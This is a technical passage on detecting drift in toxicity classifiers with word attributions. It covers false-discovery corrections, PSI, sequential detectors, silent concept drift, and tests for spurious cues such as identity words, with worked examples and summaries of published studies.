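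Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict correction in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged words that are false alarms. The team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the chosen rate. It then flags the first k words. With 5,000 words and a rate of 5%, the limit rises by 0.00001 at each position:

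| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000004 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.000015 | 0.00002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.000034 | 0.00003 | No |
| 4 | 0.000038 | 0.00004 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.000210 | 0.00005 | No |

The procedure flags four words if no later p-value is within its limit. It flags the third word because the fourth word's p-value is within its limit. Bonferroni would flag only the first word.

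In a week when nothing has changed, every flag is false, so a false discovery rate of 5% still allows a false alarm in up to one such week in 20. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Word attributions may not meet this condition, since completeness makes some of them fall when others rise. A stricter version that works under any dependence divides the p-value thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of words tested. For 5,000 words, this divisor is about 9.

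The effect of a multiple-testing correction can be hard to check in practice. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. Singh concludes that Bonferroni substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables show the same counts with and without it. At a batch size of 200, the KS test raised an alarm on an average of 0.2 of the 30 days, whereas 14 independent, uncorrected tests at the 5% level should raise one on about half of them. Singh's software may have applied the correction in both cases, because it included the alibi-detect library, whose KS detector uses Bonferroni by default.

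### Requiring a minimum change

With enough posts, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Suppose a common word appears in 6,000 posts per window, its attributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their mean rises by 0.01 from one window to the next. That change is about 5.5 standard errors, well above the Bonferroni limit, but a 0.01 shift in the logit changes hardly any decisions.

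Nigenda and colleagues deal with this by testing whether two distributions differ by more than a chosen distance ε, rather than whether they differ at all. For a word's mean attribution, the statistic becomes

t = (|live mean − reference mean| − ε) / standard error

With ε = 0.1, "gammon" still has a t of about 8, while the common word's t is negative. A team can choose ε by its effect on decisions. For example, adding 0.1 to the logit of a post at the 0.8 threshold raises its probability to about 0.82.

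A minimum change without a significance test has the opposite problem, since small samples often differ a lot by chance. Many monitoring tools use the population stability index, or PSI, which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

Singh used ten bins and the common alarm limit of 0.2. With no drift in the data, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the size of the daily batch:

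| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for n live records, and empty bins can push it higher. Even with no real change, a word that appears in 20 live posts would therefore have an average PSI of about 0.45, more than twice the limit.

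### Calibrating the alarm on stable weeks

The formulas above assume that posts are independent, but often they aren't. If a spam campaign repeats one message 80 times, the copies count as 80 separate observations when the standard error is calculated. Topics also shift from week to week without any lasting change. A word's weekly mean attribution might have a standard error of 0.02 but vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.05. A rise of 0.08 is then four standard errors, but only 1.6 standard deviations of the usual weekly variation.

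A team can measure this variation by running the alarm on past weeks that seem stable. These weeks should have no new classifier, rule change or known attack, and preferably a labelled sample that shows no rise in errors. The chance that another stable week's value exceeds the highest from n earlier ones is about 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 earlier weeks.

The team can set one limit for all words by dividing each word's change by its usual weekly variation, keeping the largest result from each of the 19 past weeks, and using the highest of these as the limit. The largest result in a new stable week should exceed this limit about 5% of the time, even if the words' attributions are strongly related. If each of the 5,000 words had its own limit, set at its past maximum, each would have a 5% chance of exceeding it, and the team would again get about 250 false alarms a week.

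The same approach works for the AUC of a second classifier. The team runs the detector on each stable week and sets the limit from the AUCs it gets, rather than assuming that a stable week gives exactly 0.5. The stable weeks should cover different seasons, because a limit based on quiet summer weeks may cause alarms when the football season starts. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (November 2026) still lists separating real shifts from seasonal ones as an open problem, along with overly sensitive tests and repeated alerts about the same failure.

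In their study of graphs, Szandala and Raczkowski set a separate threshold for each signal, at the level that produced no false alarms in 30 runs where the graphs changed harmlessly. At a shared default threshold, one measure of graph structure had raised false alarms in 87% of harmless runs. With only 30 runs, the true false-alarm rate at the separate thresholds could still plausibly be as high as 10%.

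An alarm that rarely goes off may be insensitive. In Singh's study, the maximum mean discrepancy method rarely raised a false alarm but detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced. A team should therefore add known changes to data from stable weeks, for example by replacing some food posts about "gammon" with political ones, and find the smallest change that the alarm detects.

This kind of simulation can also show how many posts the team needs. Nigenda and colleagues ran an alarm 100 times at each sample size on data where they knew the right answer. Their alarm tracked a bias measure rather than attributions. With about 2,000 records, it was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when bias was high or within the accepted range, and somewhat less often when bias was moderate.

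### Detecting slow changes

A word's influence can grow so gradually that no single week looks unusual. A sequential detector adds up the evidence over time. Szandala and Raczkowski used the Page–Hinkley detector, which is based on a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. They first rescaled each signal using reference data that they had kept out of training. For a rescaled weekly value zₜ, the detector's running total can be written as

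Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + zₜ − δ)

The tolerance δ is the amount of weekly change that the team is willing to ignore. The detector raises an alarm when U exceeds a threshold λ. In this example, δ is 0.5 and λ is 4:

| Week | Change, in usual weekly variations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes in week 6, although no weekly value reaches 1.96, the usual limit for a single test at the 5% level. A sudden change of 5 would raise the alarm in its first week. This version detects only increases, so the team needs a second running total, with the sign of z reversed, to detect decreases.

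A higher λ gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the weekly values are independent and normally distributed, these settings give one false alarm about every 168 weeks for a word that the team tracks in both directions. That is about 30 false alarms a week for 5,000 words, or about one every three weeks for 50 words or groups. A sequential detector therefore suits a short list, such as the best-known identity words, the main groups of insults, the share of unlisted words and the AUC of the second classifier. The team can raise λ until nothing on the list triggers an alarm during the stable weeks.

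## What an attribution alarm says about errors

An attribution alarm shows that incoming texts have changed in a way that affects how the classifier reaches its scores. It doesn't show that more decisions are wrong, because that depends on the correct labels, which the alarm never uses. Attributions and errors can change together or separately:

| Attributions | Errors | Example on a forum |
|---|---|---|
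| Change | Rise | Users write "1d1ot" instead of "idiot", and the classifier misses it |
| Change | Stay level | More posts use "gammon" as an insult, and the classifier flags them correctly |
| Stay the same | Rise | A harmless phrase becomes a slur, but people post it in the same sentences as before |

### Errors with no change in attributions

A frozen classifier f and a fixed attribution method S turn each text x into attributions S(f, x). The correct label y appears nowhere in this calculation, so the distribution of attributions depends only on P(x), the distribution of incoming texts. The error rate also depends on the labels:

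error rate = Σ P(x) × P(correct label differs from the decision | x)

If P(x) stays the same and P(y | x) changes, the error rate can rise without any change in the distributions of scores or attributions.

Suppose 200 posts a week call someone a "snowflake". The classifier lets them all through, though moderators would remove 10. A year later, the same 200 sentences arrive each week, but the word has become a slur in this community and moderators would remove 120. The classifier now misses twelve times as many abusive posts, but the weekly attribution record has not changed.

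*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) checked this on 1.37 million loans. A model trained on loans from 2008 scored later loans, and four monitors tracked its inputs, scores and confidence. Solozobov then reversed up to 25% of the repayment labels without changing the loan data. All four monitors gave exactly the same values as before, in every year. Solozobov acknowledges that the result couldn't have come out differently, so the experiment tests the software rather than the argument.

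In the first version of their paper, in 2022, Mougan and colleagues presented explanation shift as a better indicator of declining performance than changes in inputs or predictions. They narrowed their claims in the 2023 version, which states that the method can't detect concept drift or predict a loss of performance without labels.

Concept drift in language is often less silent than in the loan experiment. When a word becomes an insult, people usually post it more often and in new contexts, which changes P(x). But if the classifier treats the new contexts as harmless too, the word's frequency will change but its attribution per occurrence will not. Franzese and colleagues also note that hostile users often rely on double meanings and plausible deniability, which keeps abusive posts similar to harmless ones. Completely silent drift is most likely when a platform changes its rules overnight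 and its users keep posting as before.

### An experiment on early warning

When the texts do change, attributions may shift before errors rise. Szandala and Raczkowski measured this lead time in their study of graphs. Their frozen classifier could recognise a positive graph from either of two patterns of connections, A and B. Each run had 130 steps of 64 graphs, with drift from step 55 to step 115. When the drift was gradual, A eroded first and B later.

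To measure harm, the researchers used a conformal predictor, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. They calibrated it to 90% coverage, meaning that the set contained the correct label 90% of the time. The lead is the number of steps from the attribution alarm to when coverage started to fail. A negative lead means the alarm came after coverage had started to fail.

The researchers recorded their predictions for six regimes in advance and ran each regime 30 times. Their main monitor took the connections that mattered most in the reference window and tracked how much importance they had lost.

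| Regime | What changes | Predicted lead | Median lead | Runs with a positive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning | A gradually loses connections | Positive | +9 | 70% |
| Removal | The points that form A disappear | Positive | +13 | 93% |
| Mixed | A disappears and unrelated connections appear | Positive | +8 | 70% |
| Addition | A's connections reroute through new points | Positive | −14 | 7% |
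| Knockout | A and B collapse together | None | −1 | 3% |
| Harmless | Unrelated connections appear | No alarm | No alarm | – |

Five of the six predictions held, but the leads varied widely around their medians. In a quarter of the thinning runs, the alarm came at least three steps late. A step is a batch of graphs rather than a unit of time, so it makes more sense to compare the leads with the length of the drift. Leads of 8 to 13 steps are 13 to 22% of a 60-step drift.

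The first measure failed in the addition regime because the rerouted connections stayed in the same role group. Szandala and Raczkowski then added a second measure comparing how importance is distributed across the groups. An alarm from either measure gave a median lead of 8.5 steps in this regime. But they designed this fix after seeing the failure, and it raised a false alarm in one of ten held-out harmless runs.

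In a separate control, A and B stayed intact while unrelated connections became denser throughout the graph. Coverage failed in all 30 runs. The main monitor missed every failure, while the second measure raised an alarm in 29 runs.

A text monitor could have a similar blind spot if it tracks only the most influential words. Suppose users start adding long quotations to their posts, and the extra text lowers the toxicity scores of posts that contain insults. The insults might keep their usual attributions while the quoted words get small negative ones. If the attributions satisfy completeness, their sum must reflect the lower score, but the team will see this only if it records the attribution of every word.

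### Why a warning requires a second cue

The earlier toy classifier, which gives a score of 2 to any post with "idiot", "moron" or both, shows how attributions can change before errors begin. Suppose abusive posts usually contain both words, and users begin to disguise "idiot". The classifier still catches these posts because "moron" keeps the score at 2, but the Shapley value of "moron" rises from 1 to 2 and "idiot" disappears from the attribution record. Errors begin only when users disguise "moron" as well, so the warning time is the gap between the two changes. If the classifier had recognised only "idiot", the first disguise would have caused misses immediately.

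Szandala and Raczkowski tested whether a second cue matters by deleting A from the reference graphs and measuring each trained classifier's accuracy. Eighteen of the 30 classifiers stayed above the 96% threshold they had set in advance. The median lead for these 18 was 29 steps in the removal regime, 20.5 in thinning and 14 in mixed. The median for the other 12 was −3.5, and fewer than half of the runs gave any warning.

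A moderation team could run a similar test before release by taking labelled abusive posts, deleting the cue that users seem most likely to disguise, and counting how many posts the classifier still catches. If the classifier misses most of them, an attribution alarm about that cue will probably come no earlier than the errors. The test requires labels and a correct guess about which cue will disappear, so it can't cover every case.

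The length of the warning also depends on how long the second cue lasts. Across 150 harmful runs, warning length had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the time from the start of the drift to the loss of coverage. Part of this correlation is built in, because both intervals end at the same moment.

How early the alarm comes also depends on the attribution method. In a smaller test, two continuous methods gave median leads of 22 and 24.5 steps, but a score based on deleting connections had a median lead of −7 and never warned early in ten runs. The researchers explain that this score tracks changes in the predicted label, which happen at about the same time as errors. Word deletion measured on the logit is more fine-grained, so it may do better. But in the toy example it gives both insults an attribution of 0 at the start, so a monitor that checks only for lost importance wouldn't detect the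 disappearance of "idiot". It would have to detect the rise in the attribution of "moron" from 0 to 2.

The researchers also tested a classifier that looks for illicit transactions in real Bitcoin data. When they introduced a two-stage drift, the main monitor raised an alarm in all 15 runs, with a median lead of 27 steps, and gave no false alarms in 15 stable runs. The data also include a real event, the shutdown of a darknet market. Neither the attribution monitors nor a monitor of the predicted classes warned of it in any of the 15 runs. With one threshold for both classes, coverage for illicit transactions fell to 8% after the shutdown, while coverage for all transactions rose to 93%. The overall error rate can therefore improve while the classifier fails on the rare class it is meant to find.

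### Simpler monitors of the input

Szandala and Raczkowski compared their attribution monitors with ones that use only the graphs or the classifier's internal vectors. They set each monitor to the threshold they had calibrated on the harmless runs.

| Monitor | Median lead, 150 harmful runs | Alarms when background changes caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lost importance | +3 | 0% |
| Both attribution measures | +5 | 93% |
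| Number of connections per point | +8 | 100% |
| Classifier's internal vectors | 0 | 97% |

Counting connections gave more warning than the attribution monitors and detected every background failure. The comparison somewhat favours this simple monitor, because all the simulated drifts changed the connections directly.

On the Bitcoin data, the simpler monitors raised false alarms in two and three of the 15 stable runs, while the main attribution monitor raised none. That is weak evidence for attributions, since a difference of two runs in 15 could easily be chance. The simpler monitors also warned three to five steps earlier when drift was present.

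The stronger argument for attributions is that they can help the team see whether the classifier relies on what changed, which a count of connections can't show. For text, this suggests using a lightweight monitor of word frequencies or embeddings to catch changes in the traffic, and attributions to see which of those changes affect the classifier.

### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study appears to have compared attribution alarms on a live text classifier with the classifier's errors. The closest evidence comes from studies of tabular data, most of them retrospective.

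In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton would admit. They used about 40,000 visits from before the COVID-19 pandemic for training and calculated weekly SHAP values for later visits. The model's AUC for ranking admitted patients above discharged ones fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it.

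As the pandemic began, the model gave more weight to breathing rate and to how patients arrived. Its performance had not yet fallen measurably in the first few weeks, so a weekly alarm might have given early warning. But the alarm might also have gone off in December 2019, when breathing rate became more important, perhaps because of flu, and performance stayed stable. The researchers worked retrospectively and set no alarm threshold, so the study can't show how often such an alarm would have been right.

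Duckworth and colleagues suggest that if performance falls while SHAP values stay stable, the cause must be concept drift. This inference is risky if stability means that the most important features stay the same. Zafar and colleagues added noise to age and race in data on criminal defendants, and the false positive rate for the protected group rose from 38% to 70%, although the SHAP explanations stayed largely stable and the labels hadn't changed.

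The SHAP values appeared stable because the researchers compared only which features had the highest averages, and in what order. But for the false positive rate to rise this much, the scores of nearly a third of the people whose true label was negative must have crossed the threshold. Because SHAP values satisfy completeness, those people's SHAP values must have changed too. Comparing the full distributions might have revealed the shift.

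When the researchers in the same study rescaled numbers in a survey of consumer spending, two of a model's three most important features swapped places, but its AUC fell only from 0.870 to 0.866.

Whether a change counts as harmful can also depend on how the team measures errors. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model on six years of visits to an Australian hospital. Its AUC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 at the start, but its forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with 0.04 at the start. A toxicity classifier could likewise keep ranking posts well while a fixed threshold sends moderators far too many or too few.

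### Faithfulness changes over time

An attribution method's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the classifier relies on, can also rise or fall as texts change, even if the classifier stays the same. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues tested this in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (2022), using eight attribution methods and six datasets of news, fact-checks and reviews. They trained BERT classifiers on older texts, then measured faithfulness on texts from the same period and from two later periods. They expected faithfulness to fall when the classifiers became less accurate.

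The table shows some of their results, from the training period to the latest period. Faithfulness here is the comprehensiveness score divided by the score of a random word order, so 1 means no better than random. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Dataset | F1 | Scaled attention | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 89.1 → 85.5 | 2.95 → 3.08 | 1.97 → 1.99 | 1.22 → 1.38 |
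| Digital music reviews | 69.3 → 58.2 | 2.71 → 2.52 | 2.11 → 2.14 | 1.08 → 1.05 |
| Misinformation | 71.1 → 73.5 | 2.85 → 1.06 | 1.96 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
| Yelp reviews | 60.3 → 61.0 | 2.52 → 2.27 | 1.66 → 1.65 | 0.85 → 0.80 |

Faithfulness rose or fell depending on the method and dataset, and it didn't track accuracy. On news topics, the classifier got worse while all three methods became slightly more faithful. The results on the misinformation data, probably the closest of the six datasets to content moderation, are more worrying. The classifier did at least as well on later texts, but scaled attention and integrated gradients became about as uninformative as a random order. Zhao and colleagues call scaled attention the most robust method overall, which is true of most of the datasets but not this one.

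The words that scaled attention ranked highest in the misinformation data also changed, from "web", "site" and "published" to "video", "social" and "post". An alarm based on these words would have gone off without any rise in errors. The team might also have trusted the new list, although by then it was hardly better than random by this measure.

When an alarm goes off, a team should therefore repeat the comprehensiveness test on recent texts and compare the result with that of a random word ranking. The sufficiency test is less useful. Zhao and colleagues found that, for news topics, DeepLIFT scored worse than random on it, while gradient times input scored well. Yet a second classifier trained only on the words DeepLIFT selected did better than one trained on the words from gradient times input.

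Ozechi also measured how faithful the old fraud detector's explanations were to retrained detectors. Replacing the five features that the old explanations ranked highest with typical values changed a new detector's score 72 to 77% as much as replacing the top five from fresh explanations. The old explanations still did about 14 to 16 times better than a random choice, and the gap between old and fresh explanations didn't widen over the four periods. A team could use the old explanations to decide where to look first, but not to describe what the new detector does.

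The original detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same periods. Ozechi's two tests found no concept drift, and Ozechi concludes that the change in inputs caused the decline. But fraud also fell from 4.3% to 3.8% of transactions, which by itself lowers F1 and could explain up to about half of the drop. One of the tests measured the performance of a different model, a random forest, so it can't show directly why the detector got worse. The detector's attributions barely changed, so a monitor that tracked their overall pattern would have given little sign of the decline.

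### Checks after an alarm

**Input drift.** The team can first check the flagged word's frequency and contexts, the share of unlisted words, and the number of repeated messages. If none of these has changed, it should rescore the probe set to rule out a software fault, and draw a new sample to see whether the alarm occurred by chance. Reading 20 or 30 of the posts behind the alarm will often reveal the cause faster than another statistical test.

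Next, the team checks whether the distribution of scores or the share of posts above the threshold has changed. If neither has, the shifts in attributions have probably cancelled out, although errors may still have moved from one group of posts to another.

If more posts now exceed the threshold, a change in the mix of topics may explain it. Suppose the classifier flags 7% of football posts and 2% of all others. If football grows from 10% to 30% of traffic, the flagged share rises from 2.5% to 3.5% with no change within either group. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) automates this kind of analysis. It uses a decision tree to divide the data into groups, then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each change in the groups' proportions moved the average score. It also reports how much of the change in the average score the groups don't explain. The method can show that the larger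 share of football posts caused the rise, but not whether the flagged football posts are abusive.

*Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes a two-stage approach that first raises an alarm without labels, then requests labels to confirm or reject it. For a flagged word, the team would label a small sample of posts that contain it, both above and below the classifier's threshold, and count missed abuse separately from posts wrongly classified as abuse.

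The number of labels the team needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. Suppose the error rate on posts containing the word was 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, the team needs about 75 labelled posts, but for a rise to 8% it needs nearly 500. It should choose these posts at random within each group. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) warns that methods that use a particular metric to select posts for labelling are vulnerable to changes in the data and the model.

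Errors can increase because a word's meaning has changed, but also because the classifier is receiving harder posts. To test for concept drift, moderators can relabel 100 old posts containing the flagged word under today's rules, without seeing the original labels. They should also relabel 100 old posts without the word to measure how often labels change through ordinary disagreement. Because the texts are the same, any additional label changes in the posts with the word reflect a new meaning or a new rule. If the cause seems to be a spurious cue instead, the team has to confirm that the cue affects the classifier's decisions.

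These checks begin only after an alarm, and silent concept drift doesn't cause one. Solozobov therefore recommends periodic audits with labels. For example, a forum could label a few hundred random posts every month, plus extra posts from just below the threshold, even when no monitor has raised an alarm.

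## Checking whether a flagged cue is spurious

An alarm can name a word that raises toxicity scores, but the word may be a good reason for those scores. Before a team calls it a spurious cue, it has to answer three questions:

1. Does the word predict the label in the training data?
2. Does the classifier use the word?
3. Is the word a legitimate reason for the decision under the moderation policy?

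A word is a spurious cue if it correlates with the label and the classifier uses it, but the policy doesn't treat it as a reason for that label. Labelled data can show whether the correlation exists. Attributions help only with whether the classifier uses the word, because they don't take the correct label or the policy into account. If "idiot" and "gay" each add 1.2 to a post's logit, their attributions are identical, though most toxicity policies would treat only "idiot" as a reason to remove the post.

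People have to judge whether a flagged cue is a legitimate reason for a prediction. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of film reviews, where "Spielberg" and "wonderful" both predict a positive review but only "wonderful" expresses an opinion. Two annotators in the study sorted words from reviews and online comments into spurious and genuine, and agreed on 96% of them. They disagreed mainly about slang and abbreviations, which are often the words a moderation team is least sure about.

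Wang and Culotta also trained a model to predict these judgements from 200 to 300 labelled words. For each word, it finds sentences with a different word in a similar context and checks whether their labels differ. The model's AUC was 0.66 to 0.82, which is good enough to sort a long list of candidates but not to make the final decision.

A feature can improve predictions and still be unacceptable. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 study of an algorithm that predicts reoffending. People generally thought it was fair for the algorithm to use a person's own criminal history, but not their family's.

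### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, trained on Wikipedia comments, gave an unreasonably high score to "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the probability that a training comment containing "gay" was toxic was

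0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The word therefore predicted the label. To test whether the classifier used it, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity words into sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a [identity] person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all [identity]"). Every word appeared in the same templates, so any difference in error rates between words had to come from the words themselves. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless sentences far more often for some words than for others.

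Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site removes every comment above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss topics that involve the word "gay". If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than other harmless comments.

In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they still often relied on identity words such as "black" (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

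Under many policies, "I hate women" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" isn't, so teaching a classifier to ignore identity words completely would also be wrong. The mistake is treating an identity word as enough by itself to make a text hate speech.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A single attribution can't show whether a word is enough by itself. In the earlier toy examples, "idiot" had a Shapley value of 1 both when the classifier also needed "you" and when either of two insults was enough. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, replace the single number with two probabilities. Let c be a variation of the original text:

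necessity = P( replacing the word makes the decision harmless | c contains the word and the decision is hateful )

sufficiency = P( inserting the word makes the decision hateful | c lacks the word and the decision is harmless )

For "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should give "women" high necessity and low sufficiency.

To estimate these probabilities, Balkır and colleagues blank out random sets of words and fill the gaps with a language model. For necessity, they always replace the word being tested and average how much the classifier's decision changes. For sufficiency, they always keep the word and measure how strongly the classifier still predicts hate, compared with a baseline. They generate about 100 altered texts for each word.

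The researchers trained the language model only on harmless texts because a general model might turn "I hate Muslims" into another hateful sentence about Muslims. "Muslims" would then seem sufficient for the classifier's prediction, even though the new words caused it.

They tested the scores on six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets labelled for either hate speech or abusive language in general. They calculated the scores on test sentences from HateCheck that are openly hateful about women and Muslims. They then counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I love [identity]". The table names the datasets by first author.

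| Training data and labels | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences flagged, women | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

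Across the 12 combinations of classifier and group, sufficiency on hateful sentences had a correlation of 0.95 with errors on harmless ones, compared with 0.76 for average SHAP values and 0.62 for LIME. SHAP values therefore contain much of the same information, and 12 related results are too few to measure sufficiency's advantage precisely. But classifiers with similar SHAP values can have very different error rates. The average SHAP value of "Muslims" was 0.39 for the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 for the Davidson one, yet they flagged 78% and 22%, respectively, of the harmless sentences about Muslims.

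Balkır and colleagues expected classifiers with low necessity for identity words to flag abuse of any target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity and flagged 37% of hostile remarks about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". But necessity was a weaker guide overall, as three classifiers with similar average necessity (0.82 to 0.86) flagged 15%, 28% and 61% of abusive sentences about individuals.

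HateCheck labels all of these sentences non-hateful, but a classifier for general abuse may still be right to flag some of them, such as "You make me sick." Such a classifier should have low necessity for identity words.

### Testing a concept instead of a word

Some cues are spread across many words. A classifier might respond to negative sentiment in general, for example, and the attribution of any one adjective wouldn't show this clearly. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested for sentiment with a method called TCAV, which looks for a concept in the classifier's internal vectors:

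1. Write sentences that express the concept. For each of five levels of sentiment, the researchers put 100 adjectives into "They are [adjective]".
2. Average the classifier's vectors for 50 of these sentences to get a concept vector v. Repeat this 100 times with different random selections.
3. Take 1,000 random tweets and calculate whether adding a tiny amount of v to each tweet's vector would raise the logit.

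If r is a tweet's vector and h is the function that turns it into a logit, the sensitivity to the concept is

S = ∇h(r) · v

The TCAV score is the share of tweets for which S is positive.

The researchers applied this to a public toxicity classifier whose developers had already tried to reduce its bias against identity groups. For toxicity, the average score was 0.87 for very negative sentiment, 0.47 for negative sentiment, and 0 for neutral and positive sentiment. Two controls also scored as expected, at 0.88 for profanity and 0 for random tweets. The classifier therefore used sentiment sensibly for sentences about "they".

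The pattern didn't hold when Nejadgholi and colleagues replaced "They" with the names of groups. Even neutral adjectives produced high scores for most groups. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the scores stayed high with very positive adjectives, so a sentence like "Black people are wonderful" would tend to make a text seem more toxic to the classifier. For disabled people, however, the classifier didn't respond even to very negative adjectives, so it could miss abuse.

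A TCAV score measures how often the logit rises but not by how much, and calculating it requires access to the classifier's internal vectors. A low score also doesn't prove that a concept's sentences have no effect. When the researchers mixed very negative and very positive sentences into one concept, adding such a sentence to a tweet raised the toxicity probability by an average of 0.11, but the TCAV score was only 0.01. Negative sentences raised the probability by almost as much, 0.12, but their score was 0.47. The low score for the mixture means its sentences don't form a consistent concept for the classifier.

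### Finding candidate cues automatically

Templates, identity lists and concepts all depend on somebody suspecting the right cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a system that proposes cues itself. GPT-4o reads unlabelled training texts in batches of 40 and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a short line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking for "idiot" or "stupid". Another language model reviews the code and sends faulty rules back for repair.

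Because the rules are executable, the system can count exactly which texts match them. It then measures how strongly each pattern predicts a label with the odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the label when the rule matches / odds of the label when it doesn't

If 75% of matching comments and 50% of other comments are toxic, the odds of toxicity are 3 and 1, so the odds ratio is 3. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the rules on 5,000 texts. A pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction on 70% of the texts, then replicate on the other 30%. For CivilComments, a version of the news-site comments with labels for eight identity groups, the system started with 1,695 suggestions. The researchers merged duplicates, removed weak patterns and kept the ten with the best scores.

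These statistics show only that a pattern predicts the label. The system then checks whether the classifier overpredicts that label on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, such as harmless comments with an identity word. But such comments may differ from others in many ways, so the system also edits the texts.

### Verifying the cues with edits

A counterfactual edit removes the cue from a text without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava use GPT-4o to rewrite the text. A rule then checks that the cue is gone, and another model labels the new version without seeing the original label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. They conclude that the classifier uses a cue if removing it lowers the average probability of the cue's associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

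All ten CivilComments patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with more pretraining. Six of them contain identity words, which together cover six of the eight labelled groups but not "male" or "female". The table shows some of the results for BERT. Its last column is a judgement about a typical toxicity policy, and the system doesn't make that judgement.

| Pattern | Change in toxicity probability, points | Legitimate reason? |
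|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | Usually |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | Not by themselves |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | Not by themselves |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | Not by themselves |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | No |
| Interjections | −24.3 | No |

When a comment contained several of the patterns, the edit targeted all of them. If a comment called a Muslim user an idiot, the edit might remove both words, and the system would credit the whole change to each pattern. The figures are therefore upper limits, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. They also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and left the others in place. On BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed and interjections failed (p = 0.068).

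Insults, which UNMASK lists as a spurious shortcut, have the largest effect, but most moderators would consider "idiot" a good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits may still have exposed a real weakness. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their label, so BERT apparently failed to recognise much of the same hostility without familiar insults. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar gap in the Perspective API, which missed 75% of the hateful texts in a dataset of mostly indirect hate speech. A team with this problem needs a classifier that recognises more kinds of abuse while still counting "idiot" as evidence of toxicity.

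The researchers also tested language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa only six, although both had the same training data. A team therefore can't tell from a correlation in the data what a particular classifier has learned, and should repeat the edit test when it changes models.

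The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, matches pairs with a word like "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other. It failed the test for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true, but this pattern is a poor example because the test was too small to show whether the models used it. Removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than the falls of 6.7 and 6.8 for two patterns that passed on BERT. It had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with at least 75 for each of those two.

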